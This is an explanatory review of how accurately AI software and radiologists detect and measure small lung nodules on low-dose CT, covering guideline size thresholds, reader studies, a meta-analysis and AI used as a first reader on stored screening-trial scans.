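# Small lung nodules on low-dose CT: how accurately AI and radiologists detect and measure them, and what to do when they do not grow

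## What a small lung nodule is and how screening scans are read

A lung nodule, or pulmonary nodule, is a spot of dense tissue in the lung no more than 3 cm across. Radiologists call anything larger a mass. Small nodules rarely cause symptoms and are usually found on a computed tomography (CT) scan, which uses X-rays to image the chest in thin slices. Lung cancer screening uses low-dose CT, which involves much less radiation than a standard scan. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, recommends yearly screening for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked at least 20 pack-years (a pack a day for 20 years, or the equivalent) and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. Countries including Poland, Croatia and the United Kingdom run national screening programmes or are setting them up.

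Most nodules are harmless. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary care doctors, estimates that about a quarter of all chest CT scans show a nodule and that about 5% of nodules are cancer, with a rate below 2% for solid nodules under 8 mm. Doctors look for those few cancers because about 65% of people with early-stage lung cancer are alive after five years, compared with 10% of those with late-stage disease. However, a cancer 5 mm wide can look much like an old scar of the same size on a scan.

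### Causes and types

Infections, including tuberculosis and fungal diseases such as histoplasmosis, cause many of these nodules. Rheumatoid arthritis, sarcoidosis and inhaled silica or coal dust can also cause them. Other nodules are hamartomas, benign growths that often contain fat. The scan alone can show that a nodule is probably benign if it contains fat or has calcium in a central, diffuse or popcorn-like pattern.

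Another common kind is a normal lymph node inside the lung, typically smooth, oval or triangular, and close to the lung's outer lining or to a fissure between lobes. *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT* (Snoeckx, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the nodule recommendation of the European Society of Thoracic Imaging (ESTI), reports that nodules along the fissures make up as many as 28% of those seen at screening. Radiologists have to recognise these nodes by shape, because a benign node can grow as fast as a cancer, but they do not always agree on which nodules are lymph nodes. *The Fleischner Society 2017 and British Thoracic Society 2015 guidelines* (Nair, Devaraj and colleagues) shows two nodules of 6 and 7 mm in a 50-year-old non-smoker. Two observers found them atypical and wanted another scan, while a third, a chest radiologist, thought they were ordinary lymph nodes.

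Radiologists also sort nodules by density. A solid nodule hides the lung tissue behind it. A ground-glass nodule is a haze that leaves the vessels and airways visible, and a part-solid nodule has a solid core within the haze. Ground-glass and part-solid nodules are both called subsolid. A ground-glass nodule may be a patch of inflammation that clears within three months. If it persists, it may be an early, usually slow-growing adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer. Part-solid nodules carry the highest risk of cancer, and the size of the solid core is the best guide on CT to whether a tumour has begun to invade. Pathologists limit "minimally invasive" adenocarcinoma to 5 mm of invasive tumour, and radiologists apply the same limit to the solid core.

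Guidelines therefore treat the types differently. Under both the ESTI recommendation and the main American scheme, a person whose first screening scan shows a 25 mm ground-glass nodule can wait a year for the next scan, while a person whose first scan shows a 6 mm solid nodule usually comes back after six months.

### Slice thickness and noise

A CT image consists of small boxes called voxels, each with a single grey value that averages whatever lies inside it. The thicker the slice, the more each voxel blends nodule with air. If a solid nodule 4 mm wide falls entirely within a slice 5 mm thick, the nodule fills only about 53% of the slice's volume within its circular outline. Aerated lung fills the rest, so the nodule can look like a faint haze or be missed. With 1.25 mm slices, the same nodule appears on three or four of them, and the middle ones are nearly pure nodule. The British Thoracic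 Society therefore sets a maximum slice thickness of 1.25 mm. The Fleischner Society, an international society for chest radiology, allows 1.5 mm.

Noise is random variation between neighbouring voxels, which appears as grain in the image. It increases at lower doses because fewer X-ray photons reach the detector. Noise hardly matters for a 20 mm nodule, but a 4 mm nodule occupies few voxels, many of them at its edge, where noise can shift the apparent border or hide a faint part of the nodule. Snoeckx and colleagues illustrate this with a 60-year-old woman who had a 7 mm solid nodule in the wall of a lung cyst. A standard-dose scan before surgery revealed a ground-glass component that the low-dose scan had not shown, and the nodule was an invasive adenocarcinoma.

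The reconstruction kernel, the filter that turns raw X-ray data into images, also matters. A hard kernel sharpens edges but amplifies noise, while a soft kernel smooths both. Snoeckx and colleagues prefer the soft kernel for software measurement but suggest that the hard one may work better for measuring a solid core by hand. Prokop, Schaefer-Prokop and colleagues (2026) take 2 mm as a conservative limit for the smallest nodule that most scanners can show, in *Aggressiveness-guided nodule management for lung cancer screening in Europe*, the companion paper to the ESTI recommendation.

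### Diameter and volume

Some guidelines state nodule size as a diameter and others as a volume. For a perfect sphere of diameter d, the volume is V = πd³/6, which gives these conversions:

| Diameter | 4 mm | 5 mm | 6 mm | 8 mm | 10 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 34 mm³ | 65 mm³ | 113 mm³ | 268 mm³ | 524 mm³ |

A nodule's volume depends on the cube of its diameter, so small differences in diameter become large differences in volume. A nodule that doubles in volume widens by only 26%, for example from 5 mm to 6.3 mm. An error of half a millimetre in measuring a 5 mm nodule changes the calculated volume by about a third.

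The formula can also be used in reverse to convert a measured volume into an effective diameter, the width of a sphere with that volume. Nodules are seldom spheres, so "diameter" can mean several things. The British guideline uses the longest diameter. The Fleischner Society averages the long and short axes in one plane, and ESTI averages three measurements at right angles when software fails. The choice matters. *European position statement on lung cancer screening* (Oudkerk, Devaraj and colleagues, 2017) reports that in NELSON, the large Dutch-Belgian screening trial, the smallest and largest diameters of a single nodule differed by a median of 2.8 mm. Nair and colleagues describe a nodule with a maximum diameter of 8 mm, an average diameter of 6 mm and a measured volume of 129 mm³, about half the volume of a sphere 8 mm wide.

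Published conversions between nodule diameter and volume do not always match those for a sphere. The European position statement pairs "smaller than 5 mm" with 100 mm³ in one passage, although a sphere of 100 mm³ is 5.8 mm in diameter.

### Finding, measuring and judging

Reading a screening scan involves finding nodules, measuring them, and judging whether any is likely to be cancer. A reader, human or software, can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, and each task needs its own reference standard, which is what a study treats as the correct answer. For finding nodules, the standard is usually the judgement of a panel of experienced radiologists. Researchers test measurement on artificial nodules of known size, or by scanning the same person twice within minutes. To test judgements about cancer, they need a tissue diagnosis or years of follow-up in which no cancer appears.

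Sensitivity is the share of the nodules or cancers present that a reader finds. Sensitivity for nodules can differ widely from sensitivity for cancers, since a reader who misses dozens of harmless 3 mm nodules may still find every cancer. It also depends on the smallest size a study counts. Specificity is the share of people without the condition in question whom the reader correctly calls negative. The condition may be cancer or an actionable nodule, meaning one large or suspicious enough to need more than the next routine scan under the guideline in use.

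Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 15 of them have lung cancer. The reader calls 150 scans positive, including 14 of the 15 cancers, so sensitivity for cancer is 93%. Of the 985 people without cancer, 849 get a negative result, so specificity is 86%. Even with this sensitivity and specificity, 136 of the 150 people with a positive result do not have cancer.

In this field, "false positive" can mean either a false detection or a false-positive result. A false detection is a mark on something that is not a nodule, such as a blood vessel seen end-on. Studies usually count these per scan, because there is no way to count all the non-nodules in a lung. A false-positive result is a scan that leads to extra tests or scans in a person who does not have lung cancer. If software marks a vessel and the radiologist dismisses the mark, the person screened never hears about the false detection. Software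 that correctly marks a benign 7 mm scar still contributes to a false-positive result, because the person has to return for another scan.

Screening trials define a positive result differently. The American National Lung Screening Trial counted anyone who needed another scan before the next annual one, which made 24% of participants positive; 96% of those positives were false. According to Oudkerk and colleagues, NELSON and two smaller European trials counted only people referred for diagnostic investigation, about 3.5%. The position statement defends the narrower count on the grounds that a repeat scan involves no invasive procedure and causes only transient distress, though people waiting three months for that scan may disagree.

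A negative misclassification is a scan that the reader called negative although the expert panel found a nodule above the size threshold. The reader may have missed the nodule, or may have seen it but measured it below the threshold, for example at 5.8 mm when the panel measured 6.1 mm.

### How small is small enough to leave alone

Every major guideline sets a size below which a solid nodule on a first scan needs no extra follow-up. In American screening, the American College of Radiology's *Lung-RADS 2022* (2022) sets this size and assigns each scan to a category with a fixed next step. For nodules found on scans done for other reasons, many doctors follow the Fleischner Society's current guideline, *Guidelines for management of incidental pulmonary nodules detected on CT images* (MacMahon, Naidich and colleagues, 2017).

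| Guideline | Nodules covered | Solid nodule needs no extra follow-up below | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung-RADS 2022 | Screening | 6 mm mean diameter (113 mm³) | Next annual scan |
| British Thoracic Society 2015 | Screening and chance findings | 80 mm³, or 5 mm maximum diameter | No follow-up of the nodule |
| European position statement 2017 | Screening | 100 mm³ | Next annual scan |
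| ESTI 2026 | Screening | 100 mm³ (about 6 mm), if nothing looks suspicious | Next annual scan |
| Fleischner Society 2017 | Chance findings, age 35 and over | 6 mm average diameter, or 100 mm³ | Nothing routine; optional scan at 12 months if risk is high |

The diameter and volume thresholds are closer than their units suggest, but they are not the same. Lung-RADS records diameters to a tenth of a millimetre, so its limit is 6.0 mm. Fleischner readers round to the nearest whole millimetre, so a 5.5 mm nodule counts as 6 mm. A 5.5 mm sphere has a volume of 87 mm³, which is below the Fleischner Society's own volume threshold. The evidence for a 100 mm³ threshold came from NELSON, which used one measuring program. The British threshold is set lower, at 80 mm³, to leave a margin for differences between programs and between scans. The European position statement suggests the same reduction to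 80 mm³ for software that has not passed tests on phantoms, which are artificial nodules of known size.

The timing of a patient's next scan depends on which guideline is used. For the same round solid nodule of 105 mm³, about 5.9 mm wide, the next scan is due after a year under Lung-RADS, six months under ESTI, and three months under the British guideline or the European position statement.

A nodule's location and appearance can also override these size limits. Lung-RADS classes a smooth solid nodule against the lung's lining as benign up to 10 mm if it is oval, lens-shaped or triangular, while ESTI calls for a scan at six months when a nodule under 100 mm³ has suspicious features such as spiculation (fine spikes radiating from its edge). The limits apply to first scans. A nodule that is new since the last scan has had less time to reach its size, so the screening guidelines set much lower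 thresholds for concern, 4 mm in Lung-RADS and 30 mm³ in both European documents.

The American College of Radiology estimates that about 84% of screening scans fall into its two negative categories. It also notes that a negative screen "does not mean that an individual does not have lung cancer".

The American size thresholds have been stable. *Lung-RADS v2022 Update* (2025) confirms that the 2022 version did not change the thresholds for solid and subsolid nodules, and in August 2026 *Navigating pulmonary nodules* still based its advice on Lung-RADS 2022 and Fleischner 2017. *A new framework for pulmonary nodules* (McIntosh, 2026) describes the Fleischner Society's revised glossary of chest imaging, which has a new definition of nodule size and two broad categories, "simple" and "complex". The guidelines in the table still use the older terms.

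### How detection software works and where it fits in

Detection programs typically begin by separating the lungs from the chest wall and heart. They then search the lungs for candidates, meaning anything compact and denser than its surroundings. Many candidates are actually vessels, scars or folds in the lung lining. A classifier, now usually a neural network trained on scans marked by radiologists, scores each candidate, and the program discards those below a cut-off. Some newer programs search and score in a single network, but they also need a cut-off. A lower cut-off finds more nodules but produces more false detections, so a sensitivity figure means little without the number of false detections per scan.

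The program outlines each remaining candidate in three dimensions and calculates the volume inside the outline. Most programs find the edge from density and shape, which works well for a solid nodule surrounded by air. It works less well where a nodule touches a vessel or the lung's lining, because the outline may include neighbouring tissue and make the nodule seem larger than it is. It also works poorly for ground-glass nodules, which barely differ in density from the lung around them. A radiologist therefore has to check the outline. Prokop and colleagues count a measurement as failed when the outlined volume seems to be off by more than 20% and nobody can correct it; the radiologist then measures the diameter by hand. Some programs also estimate the chance of cancer. More than fifteen products for detecting or measuring nodules have European approval, but no guideline had yet included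 a deep-learning estimate of cancer risk in its rules when Snoeckx and colleagues wrote their recommendation.

Software can assist a radiologist as a second reader or a concurrent reader. A second reader shows its marks only after the radiologist has searched the whole scan unaided. The radiologist then checks the marks, which mostly adds nodules to those already found but takes extra time. A concurrent reader shows its marks from the start. This can save time, but the radiologist may search unmarked areas less carefully.

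Software used as a first reader sorts the scans before any radiologist sees them. In the most extreme version, the scans it classes as negative are never shown to a radiologist. Most screening scans are negative, so this could save more work than either of the other arrangements. But although a radiologist can dismiss a false detection in seconds, they have no chance to correct the error when the software wrongly classes a scan as negative.

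## Reader studies: AI and radiologists on the same scans

In a reader study, researchers decide which nodules a set of stored scans contains, then test how well radiologists, software or both find them. All are tested on the same scans, so their results can be compared directly, and no patient's care depends on the answers. The hard part is deciding which nodules are there, because radiologists often disagree about the small ones.

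### Disagreement between radiologists

LIDC-IDRI is a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans that developers use to train and test detection software. *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules* describes how four experienced chest radiologists read each scan in two rounds. In the first round, they marked lesions without seeing one another's marks. In the second, each reviewed the other three radiologists' anonymised marks before making a final decision alone. According to *An Appraisal of Lung Nodules Automatic Classification Algorithms for CT Images*, they sorted lesions into nodules of 3 mm or more, smaller nodules, and other abnormalities of 3 mm or more, and were not required to agree. Two radiologists could therefore disagree about whether a spot was a nodule, or about whether a nodule measured at least 3 mm.

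Researchers who use the collection often remove the disagreement between radiologists. *DEHA-Net*, a study of software that outlines nodules, kept only nodules of at least 3 mm that all four radiologists had annotated, which left 893, fewer than one per scan. The four outlines still differed, so the researchers drew each border by a 50% consensus rule. Selecting nodules this way means that software is trained and tested mostly on those that radiologists find obvious.

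Between one and three radiologists read each scan in LNDb, a Portuguese collection. In *Tri-Reader*, Tushar and Lo (2026) analysed 377 of its nodules, with a median size of 5 mm. Where two radiologists had read the scan, they agreed on 106 nodules and disagreed on 24. Where three had, they all agreed on 32, and one disagreed with the other two on 9. Radiologists therefore disagreed on about one in five of the nodules in scans with more than one reader. The true rate is probably higher, because Tushar and Lo kept only nodules that the hospital's original report also mentioned.

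Radiologists also differ in how often they mark things that are not nodules. *Automated detection of lung nodules and coronary artery calcium using artificial intelligence* cites results from an earlier panel of four chest specialists, whose false detections ranged from 0.33 to 1.39 per scan.

This affects what happens to the person screened. In *Observer variability for Lung-RADS categorisation of lung cancer screening CTs*, seven readers assigned Lung-RADS categories to 160 scans from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST). At least two readers disagreed on 94 of the scans. Individual readers called between 44% and 61% of the scans positive. Pairs of readers disagreed about whether the result was positive or negative on an average of 12 scans, and one pair disagreed on 27.

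The readers agreed much better about cancers. Thirteen of the 160 people were diagnosed with lung cancer in the same year, and their scans were read 91 times in total. In 87 of these readings, the reader chose one of the suspicious categories, 4A or 4B. The other four readings were all of one scan, on which those readers judged a harmless nodule more worrying than the cancer.

### The expert panel as reference standard

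A surgeon can remove a 15 mm tumour and a pathologist can then identify it, but doctors would hardly ever biopsy a 4 mm spot. A panel of radiologists therefore decides whether the spot is a nodule, using the same noisy scan as the readers it is judging.

A majority vote does not solve this. Suppose three experts search a scan independently, and the panel accepts a nodule if at least two of them mark it. If each expert has a 90% chance of spotting a particular 8 mm nodule, the panel accepts it 97% of the time. If the chance is 60% for a 4 mm nodule, the panel accepts it only 65% of the time. About a third of such nodules are therefore missing from the reference standard, and finding one counts as a false detection, which penalizes very sensitive software most.

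Some panels see the software's marks before deciding, which creates the opposite bias. A panel that sees a faint spot circled may accept a nodule it would otherwise have passed over, which then counts as a correct detection by the software. *Automated detection of lung nodules and coronary artery calcium using artificial intelligence* reports that a Siemens program found every nodule on 117 screening scans. Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues (2024) note in their review, *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection in CT lung*, that the two radiologists who set that study's reference standard knew the program's results.

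The choice of panel can also change a program's score on a single collection of scans. On LNDb, the software that Tushar and Lo tested found 30 of the 32 nodules (94%) that all three radiologists had marked. On scans with only one reader, it found 136 of 206 (66%). A second radiologist might have rejected some of the 70 it missed.

### Software on its own

*Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists for pulmonary nodule* (Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Yamanashi in Japan, is one of the most detailed recent comparisons. It used chest CT scans of 102 patients with confirmed or suspected lung cancer, including some whose cancer had spread to the lungs from elsewhere. These were ordinary hospital scans at standard dose, with slices 5 mm thick. Two radiologists and two commercial AI programs searched the scans separately,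 without clinical information. Two other radiologists then set the reference standard using all four sets of marks and the patients' records. They identified 353 nodules and masses, counting solid ones of at least 3 mm and ground-glass ones of at least 5 mm.

| Reader | Sensitivity | False detections per scan | Share of marks that were real nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A (19 years' experience) | 90.4% | 1.61 | 66% |
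| Radiologist B (5 years' experience) | 94.3% | 3.56 | 48% |
| Fujifilm program | 89.2% | 5.28 | 37% |
| Plusman program | 80.2% | 7.97 | 26% |

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed the software. The radiologists clearly made fewer false detections, but the difference in sensitivity depends on which radiologist and program are compared. Radiologist A found about four more nodules than the Fujifilm program, out of 353. The Plusman program was at a disadvantage because it marks nodules as small as 2 mm, and the study counted correctly marked solid nodules of 2.5 mm as false detections. Other false detections were forks in blood vessels, a joint between rib and breastbone, and fluid between two lobes.

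Ninety-six of the nodules were under 6 mm. Watanabe and colleagues report the odds of detecting these relative to larger nodules, and the counts below are calculated from those odds. Radiologist A found 80 of the 96 (83%) and radiologist B found 87 (91%), compared with 93% and 96% of nodules of 6 mm and over. Size had so little apparent effect on either program's detection that the researchers left it out of their final statistical models for the software. The programs may therefore have found small nodules about as often as large ones, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 96.

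The radiologists and the software missed different kinds of nodules. By the same calculation, radiologist A missed 9 of the 34 ground-glass nodules, and also did poorly on nodules beside vessels or near consolidated lung. Radiologist B had no clear weakness. Watanabe and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but B had 14 years less experience than A. B's higher number of false detections suggests another explanation, that B was more willing to mark doubtful findings.

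The Fujifilm program missed 18 of 99 nodules in the central part of the lung, where large vessels lie close together, but only 20 of 254 nearer the edge. The Plusman program missed 9 of the 20 masses that were 3 cm or wider, a size no radiologist would expect to overlook. Both programs missed a cancer in the wall of an air-filled cyst that both radiologists saw, but on another scan both found a ground-glass nodule that both radiologists missed. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the programs were trained mainly on screening scans, where nodules are typically small, solitary and near the edge of the lung.

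The study has limited bearing on screening, mainly because it used 5 mm slices. Developers usually train their software on the thin slices that screening guidelines require, so the software was working outside the conditions it was built for, while radiologists have years of practice reading thick slices. Watanabe and colleagues note that the Fujifilm program did well, with few false detections, in an earlier Japanese test on thin low-dose screening scans. Any small nodule that blurred away completely on the thick slices would also be missing from the reference standard of 353 nodules. The patients were unusual too. Among the 102, six had 138 of the nodules between them, and half had a history of some other cancer.

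Tushar and Lo tested their free program, Tri-Reader, on screening scans and reported results by nodule size, but did not compare it with radiologists. The program proposes nodules for human annotators to check. It runs two detectors and keeps every spot that both mark. If only one marks a spot, two other networks estimate the chance of cancer, and the program keeps the spot if their average estimate is at least 10%. It also keeps lower-scoring spots if the detectors' confidence was reasonably high. The table gives the program's average sensitivity over seven settings, ranging from one false detection per eight scans to eight per scan.

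| Nodule size | Duke University screening, public test set (198 scans) | Duke University screening, private test set (419 scans) | LNDb, Portugal (155 scans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 mm | 53% | 53% | 31% |
| 6 to 10 mm | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| 10 mm and over | 60% | 48% | 70% |

An average over such different settings hides large differences in sensitivity. For nodules under 6 mm in LNDb, sensitivity was 2% at one false detection per eight scans, 26% at one per scan and 70% at eight per scan. On the public Duke set, the program's complete output included 161 of the 167 nodules under 6 mm, but a person had to look through about 12 candidates per scan to find them. That is acceptable for building a dataset but would be tiresome for a radiologist with a full worklist.

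The reference standards probably explain part of the gap between 53% and 31% for the smallest nodules. Duke's radiologists annotated nodules with the help of AI, so the faint nodules on their list are more likely to be ones that software can detect. LNDb's radiologists annotated nodules without AI. The two collections also differ in patients and scanners, so the annotation method may not explain the whole gap. On the private Duke set, Tri-Reader did worst on the largest nodules, missing 10 of 88, similar to the Plusman program's trouble with masses.

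### Radiologists with AI's help

Most hospitals mainly need to know whether radiologists do better with the software than without it. Schroeder, Cormier and colleagues reported the largest recent test in January 2026, in *Deep Learning Model with Nodule Indexing Tailored to Early-Stage Lung Cancer Detection*. Sixteen American radiologists each read 340 scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least a month apart. When used, the software worked as a concurrent reader, showing thumbnails of suspected nodules.

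The researchers deliberately made the set difficult. It contained 133 scans with lung cancer, 61 with benign nodules of 4 mm or more, and 146 normal scans. Of 91 scans with small cancers, 64 came from early rounds of NLST. According to the trade summary *AI support enhances lung nodule detection*, many of these showed a lesion, visible in hindsight, where doctors later confirmed a cancer. A panel of chest radiologists decided by majority which nodules were real.

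With AI, the radiologists' average sensitivity rose from 0.59 to 0.73, while specificity fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. Their reading time dropped from 133 to 116 seconds per scan. The software alone had a sensitivity of 0.80, with 1.37 false detections per scan, so the radiologists would have found more nodules if they had accepted all its correct marks. They rejected some of these, including marks on cancers with an unusual shape.

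Schroeder and colleagues also measured the area under the localisation ROC curve, which gives credit only if the reader points to the right place. A perfect reader scores 1. A reader who guesses scores far below the 0.5 of an ordinary ROC curve, because a random guess rarely lands on the nodule. For cancers, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.76. Yee reports in *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT* that the gains were largest on screening scans, particularly for small nodules and for cancers under 10 mm.

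*AI-assisted lung nodule detection on computed tomography*, a conference abstract from DeepHealth, which sells such software, also reports that radiologists did better with AI. For nodules of 4 to 6 mm, their localisation score was 0.39 unaided and 0.60 with AI, so even with help they were far from finding all the nodules.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, October 2026), a meta-analysis, found seven studies in which the same radiologists read the same scans with and without AI software. Only three reported enough detail to pool. Across these three, sensitivity was 1.39 times as high with the software as without it (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.79). I-squared, the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain, was 95%, which means the three studies were measuring very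 different things.

Their individual results show why the ratio is a poor summary:

| Study | Unaided sensitivity | With software | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2010 | 74% | 86% | 1.2 | 12 points |
| United States, 2012 | 44% | 57% | 1.3 | 13 points |
| Japan, 2020 | 21% | 38% | 1.8 | 17 points |

The Japanese readers had one and five years' experience and missed four out of five nodules without AI, so a modest gain in percentage points produced a large ratio. The studies agree much better when the gain is measured in percentage points. I-squared falls to 47%, and the pooled gain is 14 points, which matches what Schroeder and colleagues found. But the Italian and American studies used software from before deep learning, which relied on hand-written rules or older kinds of machine learning, so their results are weak evidence of how a program sold in 2026 would perform.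 Singh and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats repeated readings of the same scans as independent.

For nodules of "5 mm or less", Singh and colleagues estimate a gain of about 16 points. They rightly label the result exploratory, because none of the three studies behind it used that size range. The Japanese study supplied nodules of 3 to 6 mm, the Italian one used a 3 mm threshold, and the American one supplied all nodules of 3 mm and over, including large ones. The estimate for nodules of 6 to 10 mm, about 14 points, has the same problem. Software may well help more with small nodules than with larger ones, as the DeepHealth and Schroeder results also suggest, but these three studies cannot establish that.

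The effect on false detections varied just as widely. Four of the five studies that counted them found more with software. The increase was between 0.05 and 0.3 per scan in three of these studies and 1.86 in the Japanese study. Using software as a second reader added an average of 78 seconds per scan, but the confidence interval included zero.

Another person can give a radiologist much the same help as AI. In the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial, radiologists read 369 scans either alone or with a trained radiographer's marks. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance and reading* reports that mean sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 90.8% with the marks. False detections also rose, from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan, while reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes. Some of AI's benefit may therefore come simply from having the scan searched a second time.

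However, software does not make up for a lack of training. In a British study that Geppert and colleagues reviewed, two radiographers new to reporting chest CT found 71% of actionable nodules with AI. Experienced radiologists found 91% without it, but their own reports formed part of the reference standard, which biased the comparison in their favor.

### The calculation for a million people

The review by Geppert and colleagues is the best summary of the evidence up to March 2023, when they last searched. It covers 11 studies of six programs, with 19,770 people screened. All 11 were at high risk of bias. Most either used sets of scans with an unrealistic proportion of nodules or compared radiologists using AI with a different group working without it. *Software with artificial intelligence-derived algorithms for detecting and analysing lung nodules* (Geppert, Auguste and colleagues, 2025),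 a longer report from the same team, also includes patients scanned for reasons other than screening. It covers 27 studies, all of which the team rated at high risk of bias.

In the 11 screening studies, radiologists using AI generally detected more cancers but also produced more false positives. Sensitivity for cancer rose by 3 to 15 percentage points, and specificity fell by 6 to 8. To show the possible effect, Geppert and colleagues imagined a million people attending screening, 5,000 with lung cancer and 995,000 without, based on the 0.5% prevalence in NELSON. They applied the results of two studies to this population, one from South Korea's screening programme and the other a reader study with 12 American radiologists.

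| | Korean programme | American reader study |
|---|---|---|
| Change in sensitivity | +3 points | +15 points |
| Extra cancers found, out of 5,000 | 150 | 750 |
| Change in specificity | −8 points | −6 points |
| Extra people without cancer sent for surveillance or tests, out of 995,000 | 79,600 | 59,700 |
| Extra people without cancer per extra cancer found | about 530 | about 80 |

The review's abstract gives the results as two ranges, 150 to 750 more cancers detected and 59,700 to 79,600 more people under unnecessary surveillance. The study with 750 more cancers had 59,700 more people under unnecessary surveillance, while the study with 150 more cancers had 79,600, so the ranges don't show a trade-off between finding cancers and avoiding false positives. By the last row of the table, AI looks more than six times as efficient in the first study as in the second.

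Neither study is a firm basis for such a calculation, and Geppert and colleagues call their example hypothetical. The Korean researchers compared 1,821 people screened before the software arrived with 4,666 screened afterwards. Both the people and the radiologists differed between the two periods, so the software may not have caused the whole fall in specificity. The American researchers used 324 scans, chosen so that one in three contained nodules, and an early version of a program that was not yet on the market. All the radiologists read the scans first without AI and later with it, so some of their improvement could have come from practice.

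The 2026 studies support the gain in sensitivity but cast doubt on the loss of specificity. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, specificity fell by only half a percentage point. Among 995,000 people without cancer, that would mean about 5,000 more false-positive results, less than a tenth of either figure in the table. Newer software may be that much better, but the study included only 207 cancer-free scans, so half a point is about one scan per radiologist. Only 61 of those 207 scans had a benign nodule of 4 mm or more, while in the UK trial two-thirds of all screening scans contained nodules. Benign nodules are the most common source of false-positive results from software, so a set with few of them makes the loss of specificity look smaller than it is.

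The other new studies do not settle the matter, because the meta-analysis by Singh and colleagues includes no study later than 2022, and Watanabe and colleagues tested software without a radiologist to dismiss its mistakes. For now, the Geppert figure of 60,000 or more is best treated as a warning about older software, and the 5,000 as an optimistic guess about newer software.

### Real prevalence and the value of extra nodules

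In Schroeder's set, 39% of the scans showed cancer, whereas a radiologist in a screening programme with a prevalence of 0.5% sees one cancer in 200 scans. People search differently when they expect to find something and when a wrong answer has no consequences. A radiologist in a study can mark a doubtful 5 mm spot without having to explain a repeat scan to anyone. Nobody knows how much of the measured benefit would remain in routine work, where a radiologist may read 40 normal scans in a row, so a randomised trial in everyday practice, like the one in Seoul, matters more than another reader study.

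Prevalence affects software's results too, even though software does not get tired or bored. In *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program*, where nine of 790 people had lung cancer, a program working alone classified 35% of 779 scans as positive. Expert radiologists classified 19% as positive and disagreed with half of the program's positive results. That many errors would be a serious problem if AI were the first reader, but tolerable if a radiologist checked every mark.

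Reader studies also count every detected nodule as a success, whether or not it matters to the patient. In three of the studies that Geppert and colleagues reviewed, radiologists put more scans into the Lung-RADS categories that require action when they used AI. The share rose from 53% to 66% in one study, from 28.5% to 34% in another and from 50% to 55% in the third. None of the three studies checked whether the additional nodules were cancer.

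Most of the extra nodules found with AI were probably not cancer, because the nodules that readers overlook tend to be small and cancer is rare in small nodules. Tushar and Lo also ran their software on 2,032 nodules from Chinese hospitals, all diagnosed by pathologists. It missed 15% of the benign nodules and 6% of the cancers. If radiologists' misses follow the same pattern, the extra nodules will be benign more often than those radiologists already find.

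Finding a solid nodule under 6 mm on a first scan usually changes nothing immediately, since the person returns in a year either way. It can matter at the next scan, when a lower threshold applies to new nodules (4 mm in Lung-RADS). If a radiologist misses a harmless 4 mm nodule in the first year and sees it in the second, it looks new, and the person may have to come back early unnecessarily. A complete list of nodules from the first scan would prevent this. No reader study has measured this benefit, because readers in these studies see each scan once, without earlier or later scans.

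Software may also help more with judging nodules than with finding them. Radboudumc's *AI and radiologists benchmarked for malignancy risk stratification of lung nodules* (July 2026) reports the results of LUNA25, an international contest on hard-to-classify screening nodules of 5 to 15 mm. An AI system was better than the average radiologist at estimating which ones were cancer. A program that found more nodules and could also identify which to ignore might avoid much of the extra surveillance in the million-person calculation.

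The most persuasive examples of extra detection are the NLST cancers that the original radiologists missed on scans taken before diagnosis and that AI pointed out to Schroeder's readers. But the researchers chose those scans because they already knew where a cancer would appear. A radiologist reading one at the time would have seen the small spot among many similar ones, and would still have had to decide whether it warranted a repeat scan.

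## AI tested on stored scans from screening trials

Screening trials provide thousands of stored scans from ordinary participants, of whom only one or two in a hundred have lung cancer. Researchers can run software on these scans and compare its findings with the trial radiologists' original readings, with the judgement of an expert panel or, best of all, with a record of who turned out to have cancer. The stored scans usually reflect the mix in a real screening programme better than the scans in a reader study do, and in many trials the original readings determined participants' care.

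The main weakness of these studies is that nobody acted on the software's results. If a program misses a cancer, the trial's doctors have often found it anyway, so researchers can only guess how much harm a delay would have done. The European Lung Foundation's *SOLACE lay summary AI nodule management* (2026), which describes a review of commercial programs, reports very little testing in real screening settings and no research yet on patient outcomes or costs.

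Most of these studies test software as a first reader. The program measures each solid nodule, or the solid part of a part-solid one, and classifies the scan as negative if none reaches a set volume, often 100 mm³.

### Missed nodules

*Feasibility of AI as first reader* (2025) covers 3,678 first scans from 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN, a European screening trial. Radiologists and AVIEW-LCS, an AI program from Coreline Soft, read the scans independently, and an expert panel provided the reference standard. The size threshold for a negative misclassification was 100 mm³ (about 5.8 mm wide). Nodules over 300 mm³ (8.3 mm) warranted referral to a hospital clinic, and those between 100 and 300 mm³ were "indeterminate".

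| | Software | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Negative misclassifications | 31 (0.8%) | 407 (11.1%) |
| Nodule over 300 mm³ | 3 | 4 |
| Nodule of 100 to 300 mm³ | 28 | 403 |
| Missed referrals, out of 102 | 3 | 12 |

The radiologists did almost as well as the software on nodules large enough for immediate referral. Their other eight missed referrals were people with indeterminate nodules whose three-month scans were positive. If the radiologists and the software were equally likely to miss a referral, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. Many people who are referred turn out to have something harmless, so a missed referral is not necessarily a missed cancer.

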